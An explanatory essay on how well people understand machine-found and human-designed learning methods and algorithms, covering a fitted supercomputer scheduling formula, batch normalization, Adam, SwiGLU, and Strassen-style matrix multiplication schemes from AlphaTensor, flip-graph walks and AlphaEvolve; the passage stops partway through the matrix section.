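# Can people explain the architectures, algorithms and training recipes that AI discovers?

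## What does it mean to understand a design that a machine found?

A machine-found design is an algorithm, neural network architecture, loss function, optimizer or training recipe that an automated search produced. Engineers adopt such designs because they score well, but whether anyone can explain why they score well varies greatly from one design to the next. It also depends on what one means by understanding, since a person can follow every line of a program and still have little idea what it will do.

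### The parts of a learning system

A neural network is a long calculation. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers, called weights, and adds up the products. The output of the last layer is the answer. Large networks have billions of weights. The architecture specifies how many layers there are, how wide each one is, and which layers feed which. Between layers, each number passes separately through a simple curve called an activation function. The common ReLU, for example, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Without a bend like the one ReLU has at zero, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer.

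Training, rather than an engineer, sets a network's weights, starting from random values and correcting them in many small steps. A loss function measures the network's mistakes as one number. The gradient, computed with calculus, shows for each weight how the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into new weights. The simplest is w ← w − ηg, where w is a weight, g its gradient and η the step size, or learning rate. The training recipe covers the remaining choices, such as which data to use, in what order, at what learning rates and for how long.

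Hardly anyone can explain why a large network behaves as it does by looking at its weights, even if a person designed it. People used to choose the architecture, loss and optimizer, so we could ask them for their reasons, but there may be nobody to ask when a search makes those choices.

### How a search finds a design

The searches use different methods but follow the same loop. A person defines a search space, which is the set of candidates the search can produce. A procedure proposes a candidate from that space, and an evaluator program runs it and returns a score. A selection rule then keeps or drops the candidate, and the survivors shape the next proposals. No step requires an explanation of why a candidate scores well, so one that exploits a quirk of the benchmark can survive as easily as one that relies on a sound principle.

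Evolutionary search draws its proposals from a population of candidates. If the candidates are programs, the search stores each as a tree of operations. Mutation changes a variable, constant or function in the tree, and crossover swaps branches between two trees. This takes many trials. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that a single run of the search behind Lion, an evolved optimizer, evaluated 30,000 functions, even though it started from handcrafted optimizers. Evolution can also change a network's weights directly, as in a method called evolution strategies. It adds random noise σε to the weights θ, where σ sets the size of the noise, then measures the fitness F of each noisy copy and moves θ towards the noise that scored well. The estimated direction is the average of ε·F(θ + σε), divided by σ. The method doesn't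 need to differentiate F, so F can be anything a computer can measure.

Reinforcement learning replaces the population with a policy, usually a neural network that assigns a probability to each available choice. The search samples choices, collects the score as a reward, and adjusts the policy to make choices that led to high rewards more probable. *RLScheduler* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2019) used this method to find a rule for ordering jobs on a supercomputer. Its policy network scores every waiting job, and a simulator runs a sequence of 256 jobs. The reward is zero until the last job, when it becomes the negative of the average slowdown. The trained policy is itself the design, a rule stored in fewer than 1,000 weights. In other uses, the policy generates a design, such as an architecture, which the evaluator then trains and tests.

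Gradient-based meta-learning has two nested loops. The inner loop trains a model with a learning rule. The outer loop differentiates through that whole training process to find how a small change in the rule would have changed the result. These gradients tend to explode or vanish over many training steps, so researchers usually differentiate through fewer steps. Goldie and colleagues note that this biases the outcome.

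In the newest form of search, a language model receives earlier candidates with their scores and writes the next one as code. Goldie and colleagues say such searches generally evaluate tens of candidates, where symbolic evolution evaluates thousands, because the model's proposals are sensible more often than random mutations are. They also found that the method depends on having a good algorithm to start from. But FunSearch, which combines a language model with evolutionary search, needs millions of samples from its model, according to Herrmann and Pallez (2025) in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*.

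How readable the result is depends mostly on the search space. Evolving program trees gives a symbolic rule, which is a short formula or program, while evolving a network's weights or meta-learning them by gradients gives a neural rule.

### Verifying, reading, predicting, explaining

The least demanding test of a design is whether people can verify that it does what its finders claim. A proof can settle this for an exact algorithm, but someone has to rerun a heuristic or a training recipe against its rivals. The next test is whether a specialist can read the design and follow its individual steps. Prediction is harder, because a person must be able to say what the design will do on a new case without running it. To explain the design, a person needs a tested account of why it works and when it should fail.

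A design can pass one test of understanding and fail another. Anyone with the job logs can verify the network of Zhang and colleagues by measuring the slowdown it produces, but reading its weights teaches them little. More surprisingly, a design can be easy to read and still hard to predict. Herrmann and Pallez could read all four lines of a bin packing program from FunSearch, but they still needed several rounds of experiments to find out how it behaved. A threshold that governs its behaviour appears nowhere in the code. They compare working out what the program does to interpreting a black box.

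The comparison also shows that people don't have to pass the tests in order. A person can learn to predict a system by watching it, even if they can't read it at all.

Researchers have set the threshold for "interpretable" at different points along this range. Kim and colleagues proposed in 2016 that a method is interpretable "if a user can correctly and efficiently predict the method's results". Herrmann and Pallez adopt that definition but add that interpretability should let people understand the motivations behind a behaviour and draw new knowledge from it, whereas readability means only that they can follow the text. "Results" could mean the method's individual decisions or how well it performs. Herrmann and Pallez use the second meaning, and ask whether someone looking at the program could have predicted that it would beat the standard heuristic. This is much harder than predicting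 a single decision, as a formula from the scheduling literature shows.

### A scheduling formula with one odd constant

Users of a supercomputer submit jobs to a queue, and a scheduler decides which job runs next. A common yardstick is the slowdown: the time a job spends waiting and running, divided by the time it spends running. (A floor of about ten seconds in the divisor keeps very short jobs from dominating the average.) Carastan-Santos and de Camargo (2017), in *Obtaining Dynamic Scheduling Policies with Simulation and Machine Learning*, set out to get a low average slowdown by fitting a function to simulated schedules. The best known of their formulas gives each waiting job the priority

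log₁₀(r)·n + 870·log₁₀(s),

and the job with the lowest value runs first.

The same two researchers describe the procedure in a preliminary paper in Portuguese, *Encontrando Políticas de Escalonamento Eficientes para Clusters de Alto Desempenho*. The procedure is a small version of the search loop in which regression generates most of the candidates. They simulated a cluster of 256 processors, occupied it with 16 jobs, and put 32 more in the queue. They ran the queue in 250,000 random orders. A job's score is the total slowdown over the orders in which that job went first, divided by the total over all orders. An unremarkable job scores about 1/32, and a job that is good to run early scores less. Finally, they fitted several shapes of function to the scores by least squares and tested the best ones in longer simulations.

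In that paper, r is the job's execution time, n is the number of processors it needs and s is its arrival time. Zhang and colleagues use the same letters, except that r is the run time the user requests, because the true run time isn't available to a live scheduler. Herrmann and Pallez give the formula as an example of one that is readable but not easily interpretable, and they define r as the release time and s as the size. Under that reading, the 870 applies to the job's size instead of its arrival time, which produces a different scheduler. Notation varies in this field (a later study uses r for the submit time), but the mistake suggests that a readable formula does little by itself to establish what its symbols mean.

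Once it is clear what each letter stands for, a person can work out much of the formula's behavior by hand. Other things being equal, a job runs sooner if it is shorter, needs fewer processors or arrived earlier. Because r and n multiply, run time matters more for jobs that use more processors. Going from one hour to ten adds 1 point for a job on one processor and 64 points for a job on 64. Suppose a one-hour job on 64 processors arrives 10,000 seconds after the clock starts, and a ten-hour job on 8 processors arrives at 12,000 seconds. Their priorities are about 3,708 and 3,585, and the lower number goes first, so the second job runs before the first, even though it is much longer and arrived later, because it needs fewer processors.

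More oddly, because the rule uses the logarithm of the arrival time, arriving first matters less and less as time passes, unless someone resets the clock. Early in the log, that lead of 2,000 seconds is worth 69 points. After a million seconds, or eleven and a half days, it is worth less than one. A day-long job on 256 processors that arrives on day 10 will rank behind any one-minute, single-processor job that arrives before about day 282. The formula doesn't specify when the clock starts, so an operator can't tell from the formula alone whether large jobs will starve.

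The formula lets a reader predict individual decisions, but it is much less useful for predicting performance. Zhang and colleagues compared it with four simpler priority rules on four job logs, two real and two synthetic, and it had the lowest slowdown on all four logs. When they turned on backfilling, which lets small jobs fill gaps without delaying the job at the head of the queue, a simpler rule beat it on three of the four. On one synthetic log, shortest-job-first had a slowdown of 92, against 148 for the formula. A reader could not have predicted that reversal from the formula alone. Without backfilling, the neural scheduler came within four per cent of the formula on three logs and had less than half its slowdown on the fourth. The formula is far easier to read than the neural scheduler, but a reader would have had to run either one to learn where it outperforms the alternatives.

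The constant 870 sets how much a job's lateness counts relative to its size. Arriving ten times later counts against a job as much as 870 extra processors would if its run time were ten seconds. The value is 870 rather than 300 or 5,000 because it came from a fit, which mixed together the size of the cluster, the model that generated the jobs and the length of the simulated queue. Carastan-Santos and de Camargo expected their coefficients to suit the training setup exceptionally well. Their other formulas make the number look even more arbitrary. One in the preliminary paper has the shape √r·n plus a constant times log s, and dividing out its coefficients leaves a constant of about 191. *On limits of Machine Learning techniques in the learning of scheduling policies*, by Rosa, Carastan-Santos and colleagues, reports a formula of the same shape from the 2017 work with a constant of 25,600.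 The constant grew by a factor of roughly 60 or 130 between the two fits, depending on which base of logarithm the preliminary paper used.

### What an explanation has to survive

A good fit is compatible with many explanations for the 870, including contradictory ones, and one could make up such an explanation in a minute or two. The number might reflect the 256 processors, for example, or the typical gap between arrivals.

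Rosa and colleagues found the roots and logarithms of the 2017 formulas hard to interpret, so they fitted polynomials to the same kind of simulated scores, hoping for something plainer. The linear and quadratic versions fitted almost equally well, with average errors of 0.00448 and 0.00466. Yet the coefficient on the number of processors was positive in the linear version and negative in the quadratic one, so the first seems to favour narrow jobs and the second wide ones. The linear rule produced some of the best schedules they tried, while the quadratic rule was about as bad as serving jobs in order of arrival. Someone who had only the quadratic fit could have confidently given a mistaken explanation of why wide jobs should go first.

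Their diagnosis is multicollinearity. Terms such as the number of processors and its square rise and fall together, so many different combinations of coefficients can fit the data almost equally well. This explains the flipping signs well. It explains the bad schedules less well, because correlated terms can still add up to accurate scores, and rewriting the same polynomial in uncorrelated terms would not change the order of the queue. The diagnosis is plausible, but it needs a test that could prove it wrong.

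*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sets out which claims different kinds of test can support. It is about the internals of language models, but the distinctions also apply to designs. A correlation supports only the claim that two things occur together. An intervention, such as an ablation that removes or replaces one part, supports the claim that the part matters under the conditions tested. It does not show that the part is the whole mechanism or that the effect will hold elsewhere. A claim about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different needs even stronger evidence.

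An explanation of a machine-found design should meet two demands. Someone must have tested it with an intervention that could have refuted it, and it must have correctly predicted the result in a case that wasn't used to form it. Suppose the 870 does reflect the size of the cluster. Then refitting the formula on a simulated cluster of 512 processors, with everything else unchanged, should change the constant. If the constant stays the same, the explanation is wrong. If it changes, the explanation should also predict the constant for 1,024 processors before anyone runs that fit. Before either test, researchers should try a simpler experiment in which they set the constant to 87, then to 8,700, and see whether the slowdown changes much. If it hardly changes, the exact value matters little and there is little to explain.

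Good performance on new data does not by itself meet the second demand. Rosa and colleagues tested the 25,600 formula and their own linear rule on logs from machines spanning 19 years, and both stayed effective without any adjustment. That is a strong reason to use them, but no explanation of why they work had made a prediction that these tests could have proved wrong.

Joshi and colleagues discuss a pragmatic school of researchers who would stop there, because they judge interpretability work by its measurable usefulness and worry less about finding the true mechanism. This seems reasonable for someone running a single stable cluster, since a verified rule still shortens the queue even if it contains a constant no one can explain. It becomes a problem when conditions change, as they did when Zhang and colleagues switched on backfilling, because the operator cannot tell in advance whether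 the rule will still work.

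## How well do people understand the methods they designed themselves?

People also use many of their own designs without being able to explain them, so it would be unfair to hold machine-found designs to a standard of complete understanding. Batch normalization, the Adam optimizer and the SwiGLU layer, all widely used human designs, are a better baseline. Batch normalization's inventors gave a reason for it that later failed a direct test. Adam's inventors published a proof that contained an error, and SwiGLU's inventor gave no reason why it works.

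### Batch normalization

Most training steps use a small random sample of the data, called a mini-batch. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, proposed taking the values that one unit of a layer produces across the mini-batch and rescaling them:

x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε), then y = γx̂ + β.

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance over the mini-batch, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If a unit outputs 2, 4, 6 and 8 for four examples, the rescaled values are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The network learns γ and β along with its weights, so it can undo the rescaling if that lowers the loss.

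Their reason was that each layer takes its input from earlier layers, which keep changing during training. Ioffe and Szegedy named the resulting drift in a layer's inputs "internal covariate shift" and argued that it slows learning, because the layer has to keep readjusting. They expected that fixing the mean and variance would reduce the drift. Researchers had known since the 1990s that a network trains faster if its inputs have zero mean and unit variance and are uncorrelated, and Ioffe and Szegedy extended most of this treatment to the inner layers. With their method, an image classifier reached the same accuracy in 14 times fewer steps. Other researchers accepted this explanation along with the method. *Normalization Propagation* (2016), for example, presents a new technique for removing internal covariate shift.

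Batch normalization evidently doesn't help by keeping the inputs to each layer stable. *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2018) tested this on a standard image classifier by adding random noise after each normalization step and changing the noise's mean and variance at every training step. This made the layers' inputs less stable than in a network with no normalization, yet the noisy network trained almost as well as the normalized one and much better than the one without normalization. Unstable inputs can still do harm, since the same noise stopped the network without normalization from training at all.

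Because the mean and variance may be the wrong things to measure, Santurkar and colleagues also measured how much a layer's gradient changes when the layers before it update. By this measure, batch normalization often made the shift worse. A 25-layer network with no activation functions had almost no shift without batch normalization. With it, the gradients before and after the update were nearly uncorrelated, but the network still trained far better.

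They argued instead that batch normalization makes the loss smoother. A gradient gives the slope only at the current weights, so a large step is risky if the slope changes quickly along the way. Early in training, the gradient was close to 100 times more stable along the step direction with normalization than without it, which allows larger learning rates. They also proved that, under fairly mild conditions, adding a normalization layer reduces how steep the loss can be. Other normalizers, which divide by a different measure of size and let the inputs drift more, smoothed the loss and sped up training to a similar degree.

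The evidence against the old reason is stronger than the evidence for the new one. The noise experiment was an intervention whose result could have supported the old reason. Smoothness and fast training only rose together across several normalizers, and nobody in that study changed the smoothness while holding everything else fixed. The question remained open after 2018. *Normalization Techniques in Training DNNs* (2020), a survey, cites later analyses of batch normalization that use statistical physics, Markov chains, and the separation of a weight vector's length from its direction.

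### The alchemy dispute

Five months before the noise experiment appeared, Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht received an award at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, for a paper they had written ten years earlier. Rahimi said in the acceptance speech that "machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). Santurkar and colleagues cite the speech when discussing how poorly people understood batch normalization, and they thank both men for comments.

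Rahimi granted that alchemy worked up to a point, but alchemists also believed that leeches cured diseases. A field that judges its methods only by whether they seem to work has trouble telling which ones actually do. He thought AI had become too important to society to judge its methods this way. *Google AI Expert*, a news report on a later talk, describes the remedies that he and several colleagues proposed, which were to delete the parts of an algorithm one at a time, check whether it still works, and run sanity tests on its results.

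LeCun, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, called the comparison insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He agreed that understanding is good, but argued that inventing new methods is a separate goal and that useful inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them. Steam engines, for instance, pumped water out of mines for more than a century before thermodynamics existed. He likened using only methods that have a theory to looking for lost car keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) takes its title from this image.

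LeCun's argument fits the history of batch normalization well. If engineers had waited for a correct theory, they would have gone without a very useful tool for years, and might still be waiting. But Rahimi's remedies don't require waiting for a theory. The noise experiment needed only an ordinary classifier and a small public data set, so someone could have run it in 2015. The wrong explanation lasted three years mainly because the method worked and few people had a motive to check.

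### Adam and the error in its proof

Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced, keeps two running averages for every weight w, one of its gradient g and one of the squared gradient:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η·m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

The hats show that both averages have been corrected for starting at zero. If a weight's gradient holds steady, m̂/√v̂ is close to 1 or −1, so the weight moves by about η per step whether the gradient is 0.001 or 10. Plain gradient descent would move the weight 10,000 times farther with a gradient of 10 than with one of 0.001. *Navigating LLM Valley* (Ranganath, 2026) reports that AdamW, a variant that also shrinks each weight slightly at every step, remains the dominant optimizer for large language models.

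Kingma and Ba claimed to have proved that Adam converges on convex problems, where every local minimum is a global minimum. Convergence here means that Adam's average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice of weights. In *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019) found the error in the proof. The proof assumes that √v/η never decreases, where v is a moving average of a weight's squared gradients and η is the learning rate, so that the weight's effective step size never grows. But v gives less weight to older gradients, so it falls after a large gradient passes, and the steps get larger again.

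Their counterexample has a single weight x, which must stay between −1 and 1, and gradients that repeat in the order C, −1, −1, with C above 2. The gradients in each cycle add up to more than zero, so the best choice is x = −1. Suppose C = 3, β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 0.1. Once the averages settle, the large gradient moves x left by 1.05 times the learning rate, and the two small ones move it right by 0.76 and 0.97 times the learning rate. The large gradient shrinks its own step by immediately increasing v, but its contribution to v has mostly decayed by the time the small ones arrive. Adam therefore drifts to x = +1, the worst allowed point, while plain gradient descent moves toward x = −1.

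Reddi and colleagues proposed a repair, AMSGrad, which divides by the largest v so far, but practitioners mostly kept using Adam. In *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited*, Heilman and Mohanty (2026) showed that the same failure can occur with every fixed choice of β₁ and β₂, and with AdamW and the newer optimizer Muon. They also point out that the earlier counterexamples already covered the published settings for GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3. Even a correct proof would not have explained Adam's popularity, since plain gradient descent has the guarantee Adam lacks but usually does worse on language models.

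### Why Adam beats gradient descent on language

In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024), Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues traced much of Adam's advantage to rare words. A few words are very common in text, but the many rare ones together make up a large share of it. Their toy model gives each word its own weight and multiplies its loss by the word's frequency π. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance to the optimum by 1 − ηπ, where η is the learning rate. If the most common word has a frequency of 0.1, a learning rate of 10 fits it in one step, and a much higher rate makes training unstable. At a rate of 10, a word with a frequency of 0.0001 still has 37% of its distance left after 1,000 steps. Adam largely cancels π because it divides by the size of the gradient.

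They then created the problem in a data set where it doesn't normally occur. The set had ten common classes of handwritten digits, and they added about 10,000 rare classes of five images each, made by stamping barcodes on existing images. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare half of the data, while Adam learned both halves. They used the full data set at every step, so random sampling could not be the cause. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss helped gradient descent, as the explanation implies. Kunstner and colleagues did not claim that imbalance was the only cause, and their caution proved justified.

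Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025), in *Is your batch size the problem?*, looked for conditions under which gradient descent works on language. With small mini-batches, careful tuning and momentum (a running average of past gradients), it matched Adam. On a model with a billion weights, using 16 sequences per step, it beat Adam. The text contained just as many rare words as before, so the imbalance between rare and common words can't alone explain the gap between the two methods.

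A year later, Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, tested the main explanations across text, images, molecules and DNA. (This is a different Zhang from the one behind the supercomputer scheduler.) On human DNA, where the vocabulary has five symbols and the common ones are about equally frequent, gradient descent still ended with a loss about 11% higher than Adam's. On images with deliberately imbalanced classes, a modernized network and training recipe removed 93% of the gap that Kunstner and colleagues had found, though with so many changes at once, it is hard to say which mattered. Gradient descent had a 13% lower loss than Adam on an older image network, but three changes to the architecture, including a different activation function, put Adam ahead.

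Most of their settings showed a crossover, in which gradient descent did better with small mini-batches and Adam did better with large ones. Zhang, Islamov and colleagues offer a mathematical model of this, based on simplified versions of both optimizers. The model allows for a crossover or for either optimizer winning at every size, and they found examples of all three outcomes. It rules out a switch from Adam to gradient descent as mini-batches grow, so an experiment could refute it, but an engineer with a new network still has to run both optimizers to find the crossover. In *Do We Need Adam?* (2026), plain gradient descent matches or beats AdamW when language models are trained by reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers, and it changes fewer than 0.02% of the weights.

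### SwiGLU

A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, alternates between layers that mix information across words and feed-forward layers that process each word separately. An ordinary feed-forward layer multiplies its input x by a matrix, applies an activation function and multiplies by a second matrix. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, replaced the first two operations with a gate, in which two versions of the input multiply each other number by number:

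SwiGLU layer: (Swish(xW) ⊗ xV)W₂, where Swish(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Swish itself came out of an automated search. The gate needs a third matrix, so Shazeer cut the layer's width from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the number of weights the same. He then compared several versions on how well they filled in missing text (lower is better):

| Activation function | Without a gate | With a gate |
|---|---|---|
| None | not tested | 1.648 |
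| ReLU | 1.677 | 1.645 |
| GELU | 1.679 | 1.633 |
| Swish | 1.683 | 1.636 |

This works as an ablation. Swish on its own was slightly worse than ReLU, but adding the gate helped with every activation function. Even with no activation function, the gated layer beat all the ungated ones. The gap between GELU and Swish is too small to mean much, since repeats of shorter runs varied by up to 0.01. A later comparison of many transformer changes, *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), which Shazeer co-wrote, found the same pattern. Swish alone only matched the plain transformer's final loss of 1.865, while a GELU gate lowered it to 1.807.

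Shazeer didn't try to explain the result. "We attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence", he wrote.

Six years later, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) offered a plausible explanation in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*. They studied how much a training step on one example changes the network's output on another. In a very wide two-layer network, adding a gate multiplies that influence by the similarity of the two inputs, so unrelated examples interfere less and training converges faster. In their experiments, gated and ungated networks with the same training loss had a similar gap between training and test loss, so the benefit seems to be faster training. This fits Shazeer's table, where the multiplication accounts for most of the improvement. But the theorem covers ReLU gates and random inputs, a much simpler setting than a full language model.

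### What the designers left behind

In all three cases the designers gave later researchers a starting point, though not always a correct theory. Ioffe and Szegedy's hypothesis was wrong, but it was specific enough that Santurkar and colleagues knew exactly what to disturb to test it. Ioffe and Szegedy also mentioned, as a further benefit, that normalization improves the flow of gradients and permits much higher learning rates, which is close to the later account.

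Reddi and colleagues could find the error in Adam's proof because the proof was written down, but correcting it did little to explain why the optimizer works so well. Adam's resemblance to sign descent, which researchers had long noted, was more helpful. Sign descent uses only the sign of each weight's gradient and moves every weight by the same amount. Kunstner and colleagues could therefore test this much simpler method, and they found that it handled rare words about as well as Adam. There was no hypothesis to test for SwiGLU, but Shazeer named the earlier gated layers he had built on, and his table suggested that the gate was the part that needed explaining.

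These methods are among the most heavily used in the field, so researchers have studied them far more than a typical human design. Even so, explaining them took years, and the explanation of Adam is still unfinished. Researchers can have some of the same evidence for a machine-found design. Anyone can run ablations on it, and some of these designs, such as the evolved optimizer Lion, have known ancestors. However, a search that only mutates and scores candidates does not produce a hypothesis about why a design works, even a wrong one, so the people who study the result have to supply the first one.

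## Can people explain the matrix and sorting algorithms that AI found?

People can prove that a matrix multiplication or sorting algorithm gives the right answer on every input. Unlike with most machine-found designs, they can therefore ask why it works without also doubting whether it does. One sentence is enough to explain why a sorting program that AlphaDev found in 2023 is more efficient than earlier ones. Mathematicians can describe in detail the structure of a 2025 scheme that multiplies two 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications, but they don't know why a scheme with so few multiplications exists.

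### Seven products instead of eight

Multiplying two 2×2 matrices A and B in the ordinary way takes eight multiplications, because each of the four entries of the result C is a sum of two products. The top right entry, for example, is c₁₂ = a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. In 1969, Volker Strassen showed that seven products are enough:

m₁ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂)

m₂ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁

m₃ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂)

m₄ = a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁)

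m₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂

m₆ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂)

m₇ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂)

The entries of C are then sums and differences of these products:

c₁₁ = m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇

c₁₂ = m₃ + m₅

c₂₁ = m₂ + m₄

c₂₂ = m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + m₆

We can check the top right entry by expanding m₃ + m₅, which gives a₁₁b₁₂ − a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. The two middle terms cancel, leaving a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂.

Strassen's formulas always keep the factor from A to the left of the factor from B, so they still hold if the entries are themselves matrices. To multiply two 4×4 matrices, we can therefore cut each into four 2×2 blocks and apply the formulas to the blocks. This needs seven block products, each of which takes seven multiplications, for a total of 49 instead of the usual 64. Every further doubling of the matrix size n multiplies the count by seven, so the count grows as n^2.807 instead of n³.

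Mathematicians describe such schemes with a tensor, here a three-dimensional table with one cell for each combination of an entry of A, an entry of B and an entry of C. A cell contains 1 if the product of its A and B entries is one of the terms added to form its C entry, and 0 otherwise. For 2×2 matrices, eight of the 64 cells contain a 1.

Each multiplication in a scheme corresponds to a rank-one term, written a⊗b⊗c, where a gives the weight of each entry of A in the first factor, b gives the weight of each entry of B in the second, and c gives the weight of the product in each entry of C. For m₅, a picks out a₁₁ + a₁₂, b picks out b₂₂, and c adds the product to c₁₂ and subtracts it from c₁₁. The term's value in any cell of the tensor is the product of the three weights. A scheme is correct if its terms add up to the tensor, so finding a scheme with fewer multiplications means splitting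 the tensor into fewer rank-one terms. The smallest possible number of terms is the tensor's rank. For 2×2 matrices the rank is seven, since mathematicians have proved that six multiplications are not enough.

### AlphaTensor's 47 and a random walk

AlphaTensor, a machine learning system that Fawzi and colleagues introduced in 2022, found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications, two fewer than Strassen's recursion needs. It works in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. Any product that is added twice vanishes, so unwanted products have more ways to cancel.

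Kauers and Moosbauer (2022), in *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication*, soon reached other schemes with 47 multiplications without any machine learning. They started from a known scheme, such as the ordinary one, and changed it a little at a time. Their basic move, a flip, applies to two terms that share a factor:

a⊗b⊗c + a⊗b′⊗c′ = a⊗(b + b′)⊗c + a⊗b′⊗(c′ − c)

On the right, the first product has changed from ab to a(b + b′), so it adds an unwanted ab′ to c. The second term cancels this by subtracting ab′ from c. The total and the number of multiplications stay the same, but the new terms may share factors with terms that the old ones did not.

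Occasionally a flip makes a reduction possible. Suppose a scheme computes ab, ab′ and a(b + b′). The third product is the sum of the first two, so the scheme can save a multiplication by using that sum instead. Reductions are much rarer than flips, but Kauers and Moosbauer found that a random walk includes enough of them to reach interesting schemes in a reasonable computing time. The walks matched or beat the best known count for every format with dimensions up to five, and beat it in four cases. AlphaTensor had lowered the count for 5×5 matrices modulo 2 from 98 to 96, and the random walks lowered it to 95.

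They also proved that a flip is close to the only way to change a scheme two terms at a time. If someone replaces two terms with two different ones, and the old terms have independent weights in two of the three positions, then the old terms must share the same factor in the third position, and the new terms must keep it.

People can understand how someone could arrive at 47 multiplications without understanding anything AlphaTensor learned, because the walk gets there through a chain of small identities that a student could check. The chain also explains why every scheme along the way is correct. But a walk that took different random turns could reach a different scheme with the same count, and no step in either walk explains why the reductions continue as far as 47.

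### A reason for the seven

Strassen's own scheme also lacked a clear explanation for decades. Grochow and Moore (2017) write in *Designing Strassen's Algorithm* that he found it while trying to prove by elimination that no such scheme could exist. They point out that the formulas are easy to check but that checking them doesn't show why they exist, and they set out to derive the formulas from symmetry.

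Their starting point is an equilateral triangle centred on the origin, with corners w₁, w₂ and w₃ at distance 1. The three corners add up to zero. Also, if wᵢwⱼᵀ is the 2×2 table of products of the coordinates of wᵢ and wⱼ, then the average of w₁w₁ᵀ, w₂w₂ᵀ and w₃w₃ᵀ is half the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This second property lets one write the matrix multiplication tensor as

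(8/27) Σ wᵢwⱼᵀ ⊗ wⱼwₖᵀ ⊗ wₖwᵢᵀ,

where i, j and k each run over the three corners. So far this is worse than the ordinary method, because it has 27 terms. The trick is to replace the second vector in each factor with a difference:

(8/27) Σ wᵢ(wⱼ − wᵢ)ᵀ ⊗ wⱼ(wₖ − wⱼ)ᵀ ⊗ wₖ(wᵢ − wₖ)ᵀ

If any two of i, j and k are equal, one of the differences is zero and the term disappears. That leaves the 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 arrangements of three different corners. Expanding the differences shows how the replacement changed the total. Every mixed term contains some corner exactly once, and summing over that corner gives zero. The replacement therefore only subtracts one copy of the identity matrix in all three positions, and adding that copy back gives the seventh term. This term corresponds to Strassen's m₁ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂), which is added to c₁₁ and c₂₂.

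The formulas this produces look different from Strassen's but are equivalent to them, because all seven-term schemes for 2×2 matrices are the same up to a change of coordinates. Grochow and Moore credit this result to de Groote. *On symmetries of the Strassen algorithm* (2014) identifies the 36 transformations that only rearrange the seven terms.

Unlike the seven formulas, this proof explains where the number seven comes from, as 3 × 2 × 1 + 1, and it extends to larger matrices. In n dimensions, the triangle becomes a simplex with n + 1 corners, and the same argument gives n³ − n + 1 multiplications. That is 25 for 3×3 matrices and 61 for 4×4, compared with 27 and 64 for the ordinary method, so the proof correctly implies that some saving is always possible. But Laderman had already found a 3×3 scheme with 23, and Strassen's recursion takes 49 for 4×4. Choosing different vectors can't close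 the gap, because any set with the properties the proof needs must contain at least n + 1. *Matrix multiplication algorithms from group orbits* (2016), an earlier paper by the same pair, used symmetry to find schemes by hand for sizes two to five. It describes the schemes as beautiful, but none improved on a known count.

Mathematicians also disagree about which derivations count as explanations. Ikenmeyer and Lysikov (2017), in *Strassen's 2x2 matrix multiplication algorithm*, prove the result using only basic linear algebra, without writing out matrices or checking that signs cancel. Grochow and Moore call their work beautiful but object that the proof still depends on a "seemingly magical property" of a multiplication table. The triangle derivation uses coordinates that contain √3 and fractions, so it does not directly cover number systems that lack them. Strassen's formulas work in every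 number system because they use only 0, 1 and −1. Grochow and Moore leave open whether an equally transparent proof can cover every number system too.

### The 48 and its hidden symmetry

In 2025, AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write and revise code, found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers (numbers involving i, the square root of −1) with 48 multiplications. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, note that someone had announced a similar result earlier. They asked whether the scheme needed complex numbers.

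The same scheme can look very different in different coordinates. For any invertible matrix U, the product AB equals (AU)(U⁻¹B). Rewriting a scheme this way changes its coefficients but not its number of multiplications. Dumas and colleagues apply a transformation containing a single i to Strassen's scheme, and its seven multiplications then have many complex coefficients, although the scheme is essentially the same. Someone who saw only that version might conclude that complex numbers were what made seven multiplications enough.

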